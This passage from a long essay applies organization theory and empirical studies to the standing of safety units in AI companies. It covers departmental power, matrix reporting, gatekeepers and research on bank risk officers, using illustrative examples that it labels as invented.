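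Departments also use power to keep power. A strong department can ask for a bigger budget, get its people onto the committees that set future budgets, and write rules that require its approval. In *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It* (1977), Salancik and Pfeffer argue that ordinary office politics is useful because it tends to shift power toward people who can handle the firm's current problems. They worry more about power built into formal authority, central control and regulations, which can insulate a firm from changes in its surroundings.

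This worry applies to safety units in two ways. A product group that earned the company's early profits may still control budgets after its products have become dangerous. A safety unit with a permanent veto could also keep blocking launches over an old hazard while missing a new one. Salancik and Pfeffer's argument is therefore a reason to review the formal authority of both groups from time to time.

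Managers seem to know fairly well who has power in their company. LibreTexts' *The Basics of Power* recounts how Salancik and Pfeffer asked 10 of a company's 21 department managers to rank all 21 by influence. They barely disagreed about the top five and the bottom five. Such agreement could help powerful managers stay powerful, since people take their requests to whoever they think can grant them. But the rankings could still be wrong, because managers can overlook quiet influence.

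### Who decides which uncertainties count

John Child, a British organization researcher, argued for a rival view in 1972. He held that a firm's surroundings leave its top managers a good deal of "strategic choice". They decide which markets to enter, how to organize the work, and what level of performance is good enough. If so, they also decide which uncertainties matter, and a department's power depends more on that decision than on its own skills.

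Suppose an AI company can either sell a medical assistant to hospitals or release a free app to the public. Hospitals will ask hard questions about errors before they buy, so every sale would wait for the safety unit's answers. With the free app, managers would mostly watch the number of users, and nobody would have to wait for the safety unit's report. The chief executive's choice of product can make the same safety specialists powerful or marginal, even if their influence plays no part in the decision.

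Child had criticized earlier theories for neglecting how people use power to shape an organization. In *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, Clegg argued that a similar criticism applied to the strategic contingencies theory of Hickson and his colleagues. The theory attributes power to the division of labour, but it does not explain how somebody had the power to divide the labour in the first place.

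This is a good objection, but managers cannot choose every uncertainty their company faces. A broken machine stops production whether or not the director thinks maintenance is important, and a serious accident may force a company that treats accidents as a minor concern to change its priorities. Crozier's position is between these two views. Musselin explains that he rejected theories that structures or surroundings determine behaviour, and thought that people at every level keep some freedom to act. In his view, top managers have more freedom than others, but they still have to bargain with whoever controls something they need.

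A change of chief executive would help distinguish between the explanations. If a safety unit's influence then rises or falls sharply while the hazards, the law and the unit's skills stay the same, that supports Child's view. Strategic contingencies theory has more support if influence follows new laws and hazards across firms with very different leaders. But boards often replace a chief executive after an accident, so the leader can change at the same time as the hazards or the law, which makes the effects hard to separate.

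### A testing unit in four situations

Before each release, a hypothetical eight-person unit at an AI company tests whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The invented scores below run from 0 to 10. The last column shows their product, to reflect the idea that a unit needs all three conditions.

| Situation | Coping with uncertainty | Centrality | Hard to replace | Product (out of 1,000) |
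|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company runs the test by choice | 7 | 2 | 8 | 112 |
| A regulator demands the test | 7 | 9 | 8 | 504 |
| An outside evaluator also offers it | 7 | 9 | 3 | 189 |
| Engineers can run an automated version | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

Adding the scores would put the four situations in the same order, but the method matters more when one score is zero. A unit that scored 10, 0 and 10 would get 20 points out of 30 by addition, even though nobody else in the firm would notice if it closed.

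At first the unit answers a difficult question that few others could answer. But the launch goes ahead even if the unit's report is late, so the product head has little reason to listen.

Then a regulator rules that no company may release a model without a test result. The eight specialists know what they knew the day before, but engineers, lawyers and salespeople now all wait for them. Crozier and Friedberg (1980), in *Actors and Systems*, would call the new rule an "artificial" uncertainty, one that people create through laws or lines of authority and that can counterbalance the uncertainties of technology and markets. The biological danger existed before the rule, but now the product head also doesn't know whether she may launch, which she cares about a great deal. This gives the unit influence, though it is slightly awkward, because she needs the unit to get permission and will probably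 ask for an easier test if the regulator would accept one.

The outside evaluator weakens the safety unit's position even if the firm never hires it. When the specialists ask for three more weeks, the product head can reply that the evaluator needs only one. The unit's best defence is to know things about the model that an outsider doesn't, such as how it behaved during training.

Finally, the specialists turn their test into a program that any engineer can run in an hour. Every launch still depends on the test but no longer on the unit, whose score is now far lower than it was before the regulator acted. In Crozier's general account of this process, experts gain power by bringing reason to a new area and lose it once they have turned their knowledge into rules that other people can apply. He thought this explained why financial experts, production engineers, marketing specialists and budget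 controllers had each spent a period at the top of firms. In a provincial government office, he saw technical experts lose influence to a junior official with a much simpler job. The experts' decisions had become routine, while the official dealt with members of the public whose unpredictable reactions could damage the office's reputation. By the same logic, the AI company's press officer might end up with more say over a launch than its biologists.

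The automated test may still make the company safer, because engineers can run it on every version of a model instead of only the last one. A unit that cared mainly about its own influence would behave like the maintenance workers and keep the method in its members' heads. A unit can instead hand over the old test and start on a hazard that no program covers yet. Crozier expected experts to hold real power only on such new problems. Even then, the unit's influence takes time to return, because at first no launch depends on the new work.

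### The prevention problem

Automation leaves a visible test behind, but when a safety unit prevents accidents, the uncertainty it handles can seem to vanish. Crozier observed in a footnote that people cannot gain influence from handling an uncertainty that others do not recognize. The tobacco machines kept breaking down, so the operators never forgot why they needed the maintenance workers. Crozier did not study prevention as such, but his reasoning suggests that if the maintenance workers had prevented every breakdown, the operators might have doubted that they needed them.

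Even a fair-minded manager can fall into this error. Suppose he considers three explanations equally likely:

- The danger is real, and the safety unit cuts the chance of a serious accident from 5% to 1% per launch.
- The danger is real, but the unit makes no difference, so the chance stays at 5%.
- There is no danger.

The company then makes ten launches without an accident. The chance of this is 90% under the first explanation (0.99 to the tenth power), 60% under the second and 100% under the third. By Bayes' rule, the manager's confidence that the unit is useful should rise only from 33% to 36%. After 100 launches without an accident, it should fall to 27%, and he should be 73% sure that there was never any danger. An accident on the first launch would show him that the danger was real, but he should then be 83% sure that the unit made no difference.

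The unit can escape this problem by proving that the danger exists, rather than waiting for an accident. The biological testers could show the manager, under secure conditions, what the model does when they switch off its safeguards. That demonstration rules out the third explanation. If he then considers the other two equally likely, 100 launches without an accident should make him 98% confident in the unit. The record that counted against the specialists now counts strongly in their favour, so demonstrations may be worth their time even when they already know the result. A record of faults that they found and engineers fixed would help for the same reason, if the engineers agree the faults were serious.

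### Six predictions

The theories of structure and power together suggest six predictions about safety units. These are inferences, and none of the researchers discussed so far stated them in this form. Most were writing about other kinds of department.

1. **Sharing the line's boss and rewards erodes a safety unit's distinct judgement.** Lawrence and Lorsch's theory implies that safety specialists who answer to a product head and earn a launch bonus will gradually raise fewer serious objections. The prediction fails if such specialists go on objecting as often, and on the same grounds, as colleagues in a central unit.

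2. **A distinct unit without joint decision-making is ignored.** A respected safety unit that sends reports to people who never meet it should have little effect.

3. **Influence from useful knowledge outlasts influence from rank alone.** Crozier's maintenance workers kept their power for years without any rank, whereas a unit that relies on a sympathetic chief executive can lose its position when that person leaves. This is probably the least secure of the six. Salancik and Pfeffer's account of entrenched power suggests that rank can last a long time too, and knowledge loses its value once it becomes routine.

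4. **Influence rises when the unit resolves an uncertainty that blocks core work, and falls when that uncertainty fades or others can resolve it.** The biological testing unit follows this path. A clear test would be a unit whose budget and formal authority stayed the same while a new law, an outside competitor or an automated tool changed how much others needed it.

5. **Under dual reporting, whoever is seen to control pay and promotion prevails.** Pay and promotion are scarce resources for the specialist, and she will act on her beliefs about who controls them, whatever the organization chart shows. The tobacco supervisors illustrate the reverse case, since they lost most of their power once seniority decided who moved up.

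6. **Fast growth cuts a central unit's influence unless its joining arrangements grow too.** Suppose a company has 6 safety specialists and 60 engineers, and two years later it has 12 specialists and 480 engineers. The safety unit has doubled, but each specialist now has 40 engineers to keep up with instead of 10. Unless the company adds liaison people, joint teams or other integrating devices, more decisions will go ahead before any specialist hears of them. Start-ups that grow this quickly offer the most direct test.

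## Questionnaire studies of firms, departments and project teams

Lawrence and Lorsch based their theory of differentiation and integration on ten manufacturers. Their 1967 journal article covered six plastics firms, and their book *Organization and Environment*, from the same year, added two food firms and two container firms. According to Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer (2018), in *Dusty Books?*, Lawrence and Lorsch chose these firms because the three industries faced very different environments. A plastics firm had to keep developing new materials, while a container firm mostly had to deliver a familiar product on time.

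### What the most successful manufacturers had in common

Talking About Organizations recounts that Lawrence and Lorsch relied on questionnaires and interviews with senior executives, and that some of the questions were rather indirect. They measured time horizon by asking managers how much of their working time went on problems that would affect profits within a month, a quarter, a year or longer. They measured interpersonal style by asking each manager to describe the colleague he had found hardest to work with. A manager who still had something kind to say about this person scored as more concerned with relationships. They scored goals from questions about what mattered most in a decision, and formality from features such as the number of management levels, the detail of the rules and how often superiors reviewed results.

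They compared the departments in pairs on these four dimensions and combined the differences into a differentiation score for each firm. To measure integration, they asked managers to rate how well each pair of departments worked together, using a seven-point scale from full unity of effort to relations that could hardly be worse. They measured economic performance by growth in profits and sales over five years, and by the share of sales from products developed in that time.

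These are the averages in the book. A higher number means more differentiation or better integration.

| Industry | Differentiation, stronger firms | Differentiation, weaker firms | Integration, stronger firms | Integration, weaker firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastics | 10.7 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Food | 8.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Containers | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 4.8 |

In the plastics and food industries, the better-performing firms had departments that differed more from one another and also worked together better. In the container industry, where every department had fairly predictable work, the two firms were equally differentiated and differed only in integration. This fits the theory, since departments that face similar conditions have little reason to differ. But some of the gaps are small. The two food firms were only 0.3 points apart on integration, a difference that slightly higher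 ratings from a few managers could have produced.

The successful firms also used different integrating devices. Those in plastics had whole departments and permanent teams for integration, those in food had individual integrators, and those in containers needed only the ordinary chain of command. Hinings and colleagues stress that weaker firms sometimes had too much integration, or the wrong kind, a finding that later writers tend to forget. A weekly committee, for example, can needlessly delay a decision that one manager could make quickly.

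Lawrence and Lorsch then looked at why some integrators were more effective than others. In the successful plastics firms, managers attributed the integrators' influence to their knowledge. In weaker firms, they more often mentioned the integrators' formal position or closeness to top management. The more effective integrators also believed that their superiors judged them by the results of the whole product. In the successful firms, influence lay at whatever level had the relevant information. This was near the top in container firms, where a senior manager could easily grasp the facts, and further down in plastics firms. A safety dispute about a new kind of fault resembles the plastics case, so a chief executive with little time to study it is probably the wrong person to settle it.

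To find out how firms handled conflict, the researchers asked managers how well various proverbs described their own organization. Some proverbs were about reasoning a problem through, some about smoothing it over, and others about the stronger side getting its way. Managers in the most successful firms reported more open argument. This is encouraging for safety specialists who like to put their case plainly, although the managers' ratings don't show what people actually did in meetings.

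The sample is only ten firms, but chance is a smaller worry than the many other differences between successful and unsuccessful firms. Successful firms may have better patents or a better chief executive, and they can more easily afford integrators. If exactly two of the six plastics firms combined high differentiation with good integration, those two would be the best performers by chance one time in 15. The result would also match the theory by chance half the time in the pair of food firms, and half the time in the pair of container firms. All three results would occur together by chance about once in 60 tries.

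People also describe a group more favorably when they think it has succeeded. The psychologist Barry Staw showed this in 1975 by having small groups of students forecast a company's sales and earnings, then telling them at random that they had done well or badly. Students who thought they had done well remembered their group as more cohesive and better at communicating. Managers in a profitable plastics firm could have overrated their departments' collaboration in the same way. The differentiation scores are probably less affected, because managers have little reason to feel proud of spending 40% of the week on problems that are a year away.

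Tosi, Aldag and Storey raised a different objection in 1973. Lawrence and Lorsch had measured how uncertain a department's surroundings were by asking managers how clear their information was, how well they understood cause and effect, and how long they waited to learn whether they had been right. Tosi and his colleagues gave these questions to managers in a range of industries. The answers were not very consistent with one another, and they bore little relation to how much the firms' markets, technology and earnings had actually fluctuated. This weakens the claim that successful firms match their structure to their surroundings, because Lawrence and Lorsch may not have measured the surroundings properly. It has less effect on the link between integration and performance, which did not use those questions.

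### When joining units together helps

If Lawrence and Lorsch were right, more integration should be worthwhile in some organizations and wasted effort in others. Virpi Turkulainen and Mikko Ketokivi tested this in 2013 with data from 266 manufacturing plants, a far larger sample than Lawrence and Lorsch's ten firms. They found that integration helped performance more where the organization and its task were complex, and that it might even hurt performance where they were simple.

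To illustrate such a result with invented numbers, suppose that each extra point of integration changes a plant's performance by −0.10 + 0.05 × complexity, with complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. At a complexity of 1, an extra point lowers performance by 0.05 because people spend time in unnecessary meetings. At 2 it makes no difference, and at 6 it raises performance by 0.20. A researcher who averaged over all the plants would find a modest benefit and might recommend more liaison people for every plant, including those that would perform better with fewer.

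By this reasoning, a start-up with six engineers and one product would gain little from a matrix and a launch committee, because the safety specialist can talk to everyone directly. The same company with 400 engineers and ten products probably needs both. But Turkulainen and Ketokivi studied each established plant at only one level of complexity and did not follow any as it grew, so we can only guess when a growing company would start to need them.

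Jansen, Tempelaar and colleagues (2009), in *Structural Differentiation and Ambidexterity*, asked how separating units leads to ambidexterity, a firm's ability to develop new products for new markets while it keeps improving the old ones. Their scale for separation is unusually relevant to safety units because two of its six statements are that line and staff departments are clearly separated and that the firm has units that focus on either the short term or the long term.

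Jansen and his colleagues wrote to the executive directors of 4,000 companies in 2005 and received 452 replies. A year later they asked the same 452 people about innovation and got usable answers from 230, about 6% of the firms originally contacted. Firms that scored one standard deviation higher on separation, a typical difference between firms, scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on ambidexterity. When the researchers added four integrating arrangements to the analysis, the figure fell to 0.11, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

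The amount of the benefit that went through each arrangement is the product of two coefficients, one for the link from separation to the arrangement and one for the link from the arrangement to ambidexterity.

| Arrangement | Separation → arrangement | Arrangement → ambidexterity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior managers' bonuses depend on firm results | 0.30 | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.02 |
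| Senior managers get on and support each other | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Liaison people, task forces and joint teams | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Employees have many informal contacts | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.12 of the original 0.23, leaving 0.11, so about half of the benefit of separation ran through these arrangements. Jansen and colleagues describe the effect as operating through good relations among senior managers and through liaison people and teams. This slightly overstates the result, because those two paths carry only about a third of the effect, and the remaining 0.11 could be real even though it was not statistically significant.

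Separated firms were more likely to pay their senior managers for the results of the whole firm, presumably to make them cooperate, but these shared bonuses had no detectable link with ambidexterity. Jansen and his colleagues suggest that people cooperate when they depend on each other's work, and that tying their pay together is a poor substitute. The study therefore doesn't support using a common bonus to bring a product head and a head of safety together. It also doesn't show that such a bonus would corrupt the head of safety's judgement, because it didn't measure that.

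Lawrence and Lorsch's theory implies that liaison people and teams should help more in firms whose units differ more. Jansen and his colleagues tested for this in the same data and found no sign of it. Separated firms had more joint teams, but the teams seemed to help them no more than they helped other firms. A sample of 230 firms can easily miss such an effect, and Turkulainen and Ketokivi did find that the value of integration varied with complexity. Still, the result weakens the case for matching the number of liaison people to how much two units differ. It does not contradict the more basic idea that a separated unit gains much of its value through its connections.

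The one-year gap between the surveys stops executives from answering both sets of questions in the same mood, but it does not show that separate units and joint teams made firms more innovative. Jansen and his colleagues did not account for how innovative each firm already was in 2005, so innovative firms may have set up more of these units and teams.

### What gave brewery departments their power

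According to the theory of strategic contingencies, a department gets its power from coping with uncertainty, being central and being hard to replace. Hickson's team, with Bob Hinings as lead author, tested the theory in 1974 on 28 departments in seven breweries and packaging firms. Each firm had an engineering, a marketing, a production and an accounting department. The team scored the three conditions separately from power. It measured power in several ways, including how much influence managers thought each department had, what formal authority the department held, and how far it took part in decisions.

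Coping with uncertainty mattered most for a department's power, followed by immediacy, or how quickly the rest of the firm would feel it if the department stopped work. Being hard to replace came third, and pervasiveness, the number of other departments it dealt with, came last. Immediacy and pervasiveness are the two parts of centrality in the theory, but a department can have one without the other. A safety unit that collects a monthly form from every department is connected to all of them, yet if it closed, most might not notice until the end of the quarter. Judging by the brewery results, it would have less power than a unit that deals with one product team and can say the same day whether a strange test result is dangerous.

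The order of the four conditions is less certain than the general finding, because 28 departments are too few to rank them precisely. If the true correlation between coping with uncertainty and power were 0.6, most samples of this size would give a figure between about 0.3 and 0.8, so two neighbouring conditions could easily swap places in another set of breweries. The departments are also not fully independent cases, since each group of four shares a chief executive, and when one department gains influence another often loses it.

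The brewery study also cannot separate the theory from Child's rival account, in which top managers choose which uncertainties matter. Under either account, if a brewery's director decides to compete through advertising, marketing will score high on both coping with uncertainty and power. Telling the accounts apart would require following departments through a change of strategy, but the team measured them at only one time.

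### Dividing influence between two bosses

Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen of MIT looked more closely at how engineers in a matrix work with their two bosses. Their 1981 paper, *Project Performance and the Locus of Influence in the R&D Matrix*, reports a survey of research and development staff in two government laboratories, three non-profit firms and five companies in aerospace, electronics and consumer goods. More than 2,000 people in 201 project teams took part, and at least 82% of the staff in every organization replied. About half of the teams had no matrix. Katz and Allen analyzed only the 104 in which at least a quarter of the members reported to both a project manager and a functional manager, neither of whom reported to the other.

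The project manager has to get a product out on schedule and within budget, while the functional manager runs a department of specialists and is responsible for technical quality. Without a check from the other, functional managers may hold a product back too long, since engineers can always improve it a little with more time, and project managers may give up quality to meet the date. A product head and a head of safety who share a specialist have much the same conflict.

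Katz and Allen asked the engineers whether the project manager or the functional manager had more influence over the details of their work, their pay and promotion, the choice of people for the project, and the running of the wider organization. The engineers answered on a scale from 1 (the project manager dominated) to 7 (the functional manager dominated). The researchers averaged the answers within each team. They classed an average below 3.5 as dominance by the project manager, one above 4.5 as dominance by the functional manager, and anything in between as balanced.

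For example, five engineers who answer 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 average 4, so their team counts as balanced. Five who answer 1, 1, 4, 7 and 7 have the same average, though two of them see one boss firmly in charge and two see the other. Katz and Allen checked statistically that members of a team agreed well enough to justify averaging their answers, so few teams were probably like the second one.

To measure performance, the researchers asked managers at least one level above both bosses to rate, on a five-point scale, whether each team was doing better or worse than expected. Four or five managers rated the typical project, and they mostly agreed with each other.

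| Area of influence | Who usually dominated | What went with the best ratings in 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the work | Project manager, in more than half of the teams | Balance, though the result fell just short of significance |
| Pay and promotion | Functional manager, in almost 80% | Balance |
| Choice of people | Functional manager, by a smaller margin | No clear pattern |
| The wider organization | Either one; balanced in only 13% | Project manager |

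Katz and Allen had expected balance to be best everywhere. For influence in the wider organization it was the worst arrangement, and even teams with a dominant functional manager did better. When they combined the three areas inside the project into one score, balance was clearly best. In 1981 they therefore advised sharing influence inside the project and giving the project manager more influence outside it.

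The article published in the *Academy of Management Journal* in 1985 covers 86 teams in nine organizations and differs from the working paper on who should control the technical details. Teams still performed best when influence over pay and promotion was balanced and when the project manager had more influence in the wider organization. But performance was now highest when the functional manager had more influence over the technical details. The working paper's advice to share that influence rested on a result that was not quite significant, so the change is not very surprising.

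In the Friday dispute, the 1985 pattern would let the head of safety decide how the specialist tests the product and what counts as a fault. The two bosses would share decisions about her pay, and the product head would have more influence with senior managers. This arrangement is sensible until the specialist finds the fault on Wednesday. Whether to launch isn't a technical detail, so the product head would probably win the dispute by having more influence.

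The result doesn't establish that firms should make project managers stronger. Senior managers rated the projects' performance and also decide whose requests to grant. If they like a project manager, they may both give her money and people and think well of her project. Success might also have made project managers influential, so Katz and Allen looked separately at managers who had been on their projects for less than two years, too short a time to earn much of a reputation from them. Among these teams, the average rating was 3.56 where the project manager dominated in the wider organization, 3.22 where the functional manager did, and 3.07 where neither did. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on managers who had been in place for a long time. But the comparison can't rule out that companies give their most promising new projects to managers who are already influential.

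Another weakness of the seven-point scale matters more for the surprising result: it measures which manager has more influence, but not how much the two have together. Two equally powerful managers score a 4, and so do two managers nobody listens to. Projects with two ignored managers would probably do badly, which would lower the average performance of balanced projects. Katz and Allen instead suggest that engineers can tolerate conflict inside a project if it is clear which manager connects them to the rest of the organization. Both explanations may be partly right, so a head of safety who is told that equal power is bad for performance has reason to ask how much power the equal managers had.

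Katz and Allen found that engineers saw the manager with more influence in the wider organization as having better contacts inside and outside it, and as better at obtaining resources and settling conflicts between groups. For example, they rated the functional manager's internal contacts 0.63 points above the project manager's when they thought the functional manager had more influence, and 0.28 points below when they thought the project manager had more. The same engineers answered both sets of questions, so some of this pattern may reflect a general impression of who is important. The results still suggest that a head of safety who can find engineers a spare test machine will gain more standing with them than one who has only a formal position.

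Katz and Allen point out that if the department head alone tells an engineer about her raise, she will conclude that only he matters, even if both bosses argued over it for hours. They call this a paper matrix, because the second reporting line exists only on the organization chart. In their sample, functional managers seemed to control pay in almost four out of five teams, so most of these matrices may have been partly on paper. A company with dual reporting can correct that impression fairly easily by having both bosses at the meeting.

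This gives limited support to the idea that a specialist follows whoever seems to control her pay. Katz and Allen assumed that engineers behave this way and measured how the projects turned out, but they did not record whose instructions an engineer followed when her bosses disagreed. In more than half of the teams, the project manager dominated the details of the work, whereas functional managers should have done so if perceived control over pay decided everything. Daily contact apparently gives a manager some influence even without the power to grant a raise. This is a reason for some caution about how far a central unit's control of pay will protect a safety specialist who sits with a product team.

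The findings did not hold equally in all sectors. Among government projects, performance was highest when the project manager controlled pay. The project manager dominated in the wider organization in all of these projects, so Katz and Allen couldn't test their most surprising result in that sector. In non-profit firms, it made no difference who had more influence over the details of the work.

### The people who carry information across

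Someone has to carry knowledge between groups, however managers divide their influence. Katz and Tushman (1980), in *The Influence of Gatekeepers on Project Performance in a Major R&D Facility*, studied the people who did this for about 60 project groups in one American corporation's laboratory. Their measure of communication is better than most in this literature because it didn't rely on general impressions. They asked all 345 professionals to note whom they had talked to about work on one randomly chosen day a week for fifteen weeks. The response rate was 93%, and both people reported 68% of the conversations inside the laboratory.

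A gatekeeper was someone in the top fifth of the department both for internal conversations and for conversations with people outside the company. Twenty of the project groups had a gatekeeper. Seven department managers and two laboratory directors rated the projects they knew on a scale from 1 to 7.

Having a gatekeeper correlated with better ratings in product development (0.51) and worse ratings in research (−0.47). Ratings in technical service, the routine improvement of existing products, did not differ with or without one. Averaging over the whole laboratory would have made gatekeepers seem to have no effect. Katz and Tushman attribute the contrast between research and development to the fact that researchers share a language with outsiders and developers do not. Technical service, like development, is specific to the firm, but its technology changes slowly, so senior managers may be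 able to pass on what little is new.

These are correlations from one laboratory, and the causation may run the other way. A research project in trouble might attract an experienced person with many contacts, which would make gatekeepers look harmful. But all of the gatekeepers had been in their groups for almost two years or more, so any such person would not have arrived recently.

The more useful finding for safety work may be how gatekeepers affected their colleagues. Among development and service projects without a gatekeeper, those whose members talked more to outsiders were rated worse. The reverse was true of projects with a gatekeeper, even when the researchers left out the gatekeeper's own conversations. Katz and Tushman infer that gatekeepers taught their colleagues how to talk to outsiders, as well as passing on news. A safety liaison could do the same by showing product engineers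 how to read a test report and whom to ask about it, which would also make the team less dependent on one person's summary.

Supervisors were poor substitutes for gatekeepers. When a supervisor was not a gatekeeper, more contact with outsiders was associated with lower project ratings. These supervisors were no better at translating what they heard because of their rank. A company may see the same result if it names product managers as safety contacts because they are senior and already attend the meetings.

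Katz and Tushman also warn against making the gatekeeper role too official. Engineers bring gatekeepers half-formed ideas and mistakes, and they will stop if they expect to be personally evaluated. This problem is especially acute for safety liaisons, since reporting mistakes may be part of their job. A company could address it by having one person advise engineers and another write the formal assessments. The laboratory data don't test that solution, but they do suggest that a liaison takes a long time to become effective.

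### A cancelled launch would have counted as a failure

All of these performance studies defined success roughly as a line manager would. Lawrence and Lorsch gave a plastics firm credit for sales of new products. In Jansen's survey, a firm scored higher if its director agreed that it commercialized products and services that were completely new to it. Katz and Allen judged a project by the opinions of senior managers who were waiting for its results. A safety unit that rightly stopped a dangerous product would have lowered the first two scores and probably the third.

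Katz and Allen's functional managers are the closest match to a head of safety, because they sometimes delay a project for the sake of quality. But they still want the product to come out, and customers will complain about a badly made radar. None of these studies included a unit whose purpose was to slow others down when necessary, or measured the harm a department had prevented. The studies therefore give better evidence on whether specialists and line managers can work together than on who should win when they can't.

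Adding a question about accidents to the questionnaires would not have solved this, because serious accidents are too rare. Suppose a strong safety unit halves the chance of a serious accident from 1% per project to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 4,700 projects with strong units and 4,700 with weak ones. Katz and Allen's 104 projects would have produced about one accident. Injuries at work and losses on bank loans are far more common, so researchers can at least count those.

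## Statistical studies of risk and safety staff and company results

Bad loans at banks and injuries at construction firms are common enough for researchers to study whether a stronger risk or safety department reduces them. The main difficulty is that a careful firm may both give its specialists more standing and take fewer risks.

Suppose 50 cautious banks lose 2% of their loans and 50 bold banks lose 6%, and risk officers make no difference to either. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones have a powerful risk officer, the banks with such an officer will lose an average of 2.8% and the others 5.2%. A researcher who only compared these two averages would conclude that powerful risk officers nearly halve losses.

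The bias can also make risk and safety staff look less effective than they are. A bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong risk officer to control them, and she will look ineffective even if the losses would have been worse without her. Similarly, a firm may promote its head of safety because it has just had an accident.

### Bank risk officers in the financial crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk function at 72 large US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007. From company filings for 1994 to 2009 they recorded:

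- whether the bank had a chief risk officer, responsible for risk across the whole company
- whether this person was an executive officer
- whether this person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay, without shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
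- whether that committee met more often than the average one

Ellul and Yerramilli combined these six measures into an index by principal component analysis, which gives the most weight to measures that tend to rise and fall together. The index captures signs of rank and board attention rather than changes in decisions. The pay measure is also crude, because companies disclose pay only for their top five executives. For a risk officer outside that group, they assumed pay slightly below that of the fifth-highest-paid executive. If a bank had no risk officer, they used the finance chief's pay where they could find it.

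The study's main measure of risk was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about a dozen days. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008. Tail risk was about 11% lower when the index was one standard deviation higher, which would mean an average fall of about 8.9% on the worst days instead of 10%.

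It is less clear how the risk function achieved this. Banks with a high index at first seemed to hold fewer of the private mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis. That link faded once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks.

Some of Ellul and Yerramilli's own evidence supports the objection about careful firms. Banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk functions over the next decade, and they did not strengthen them more than other banks did. If banks adjusted their controls to their risks, the worst-hit banks should have made the biggest changes. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly rigid and affects both its controls and its behaviour.

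They dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself in other years between 1995 and 2010, which removes the effect of any permanent attitude. Tail risk was still about 13% lower, roughly 4.1% instead of the usual 4.7%, in the year after a bank's index was one standard deviation higher. But this comparison cannot remove the effect of a change in attitude. For example, a new chief executive who sells risky assets and promotes the risk officer in the same year would produce the same pattern.

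Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. A single bank's change of attitude can't easily explain what its peers did years earlier, and the link between the index and tail risk remained. However, banks of similar size tend to do similar business under similar rules, which may affect their risk directly. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changing attitudes cannot explain the whole result, which seems fair.

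They also tried to find out which part of the index was responsible. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with an experienced and active board committee, while higher profits were associated with a risk officer whose pay was closer to the chief executive's. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither part alone had a clear link with tail risk. The study therefore gives better support for a strong risk function as a whole than for a highly paid risk officer.

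Shares of banks with a high index did better than those of other banks only during the crisis. A chief executive who watched the share price would therefore have seen little reason to strengthen the risk function until the crisis came, when it was too late.

### Whom the risk officer reports to

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, measured a risk officer's standing by whom the officer reported to. They studied 85 US banks, whose shares lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, they found that returns were about 24 percentage points higher if the risk officer reported to the board and 28 points lower if the officer reported to the chief executive.

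These differences are very large, but only seven of the banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. If one of the seven did 70 points better for some unrelated reason, that alone would raise the group's average by 10 points.

The direction of the second result is also odd. The other 72 banks had no chief risk officer or had one who reported to somebody else. Aebi and colleagues note that before the crisis most banks had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the finance chief. A risk officer who reports directly to the chief executive ranks higher, yet the banks with this arrangement did worse. They suggest that a chief executive who wants growth may neglect the risk officer's concerns. That could explain why the reporting line didn't help, but not why these banks did worse than banks with no risk officer.

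Aebi and colleagues recorded the reporting lines as they stood in 2006, so losses in the crisis cannot have caused them. The results held when they controlled for how each bank's shares had done in the 1998 crisis, a rough sign of how cautious the bank usually was. But they acknowledge that they had no valid way to correct for hidden differences between banks, so the study is weak support for the common advice that a head of safety should report to the board.

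The results for risk committees are more plausible. Having a committee was associated with returns 31 points lower, but each meeting during the year was associated with returns about 5 points higher. On these figures, a bank whose committee met four times a year would have returns about 12 points lower than a bank without a committee, while a bank whose committee met eight times would have returns about 8 points higher.

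### When the law requires a risk officer

A law can avoid the objection about careful firms because it makes reluctant firms do what careful ones already chose to do. The Dodd–Frank Act, a 2010 US financial reform, required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to add risk committees or risk officers with banks that already had them. It also compared banks just above and just below the size at which each requirement began. Neither the committees nor the risk officers reduced risk, and one comparison gave weak evidence that risk officers increased it.

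This does not necessarily contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, because they measured how strong a risk function was, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues mostly measured whether one existed. They counted any executive with "risk" in the job title as a risk officer, and they could not tell from company filings whether that person reported to the chief executive, as the law required. A reluctant bank could easily have appointed a risk officer and then ignored her. Banks did write more about risk, with the average annual filing using the word 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. The study covered only 94 banks, and fewer still were near the size limits, so it could also have missed a moderate benefit.

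A risk officer without influence may even do some harm. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. They attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel free to be less careful afterwards. Managers at an AI company could react the same way after it appoints a well-known head of safety.

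### A cut-off in a mortgage lender's rules

*Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) comes closest to a causal test. It uses about 75,000 mortgage applications to a single large European bank to estimate the effect of requiring the risk department to approve a loan.

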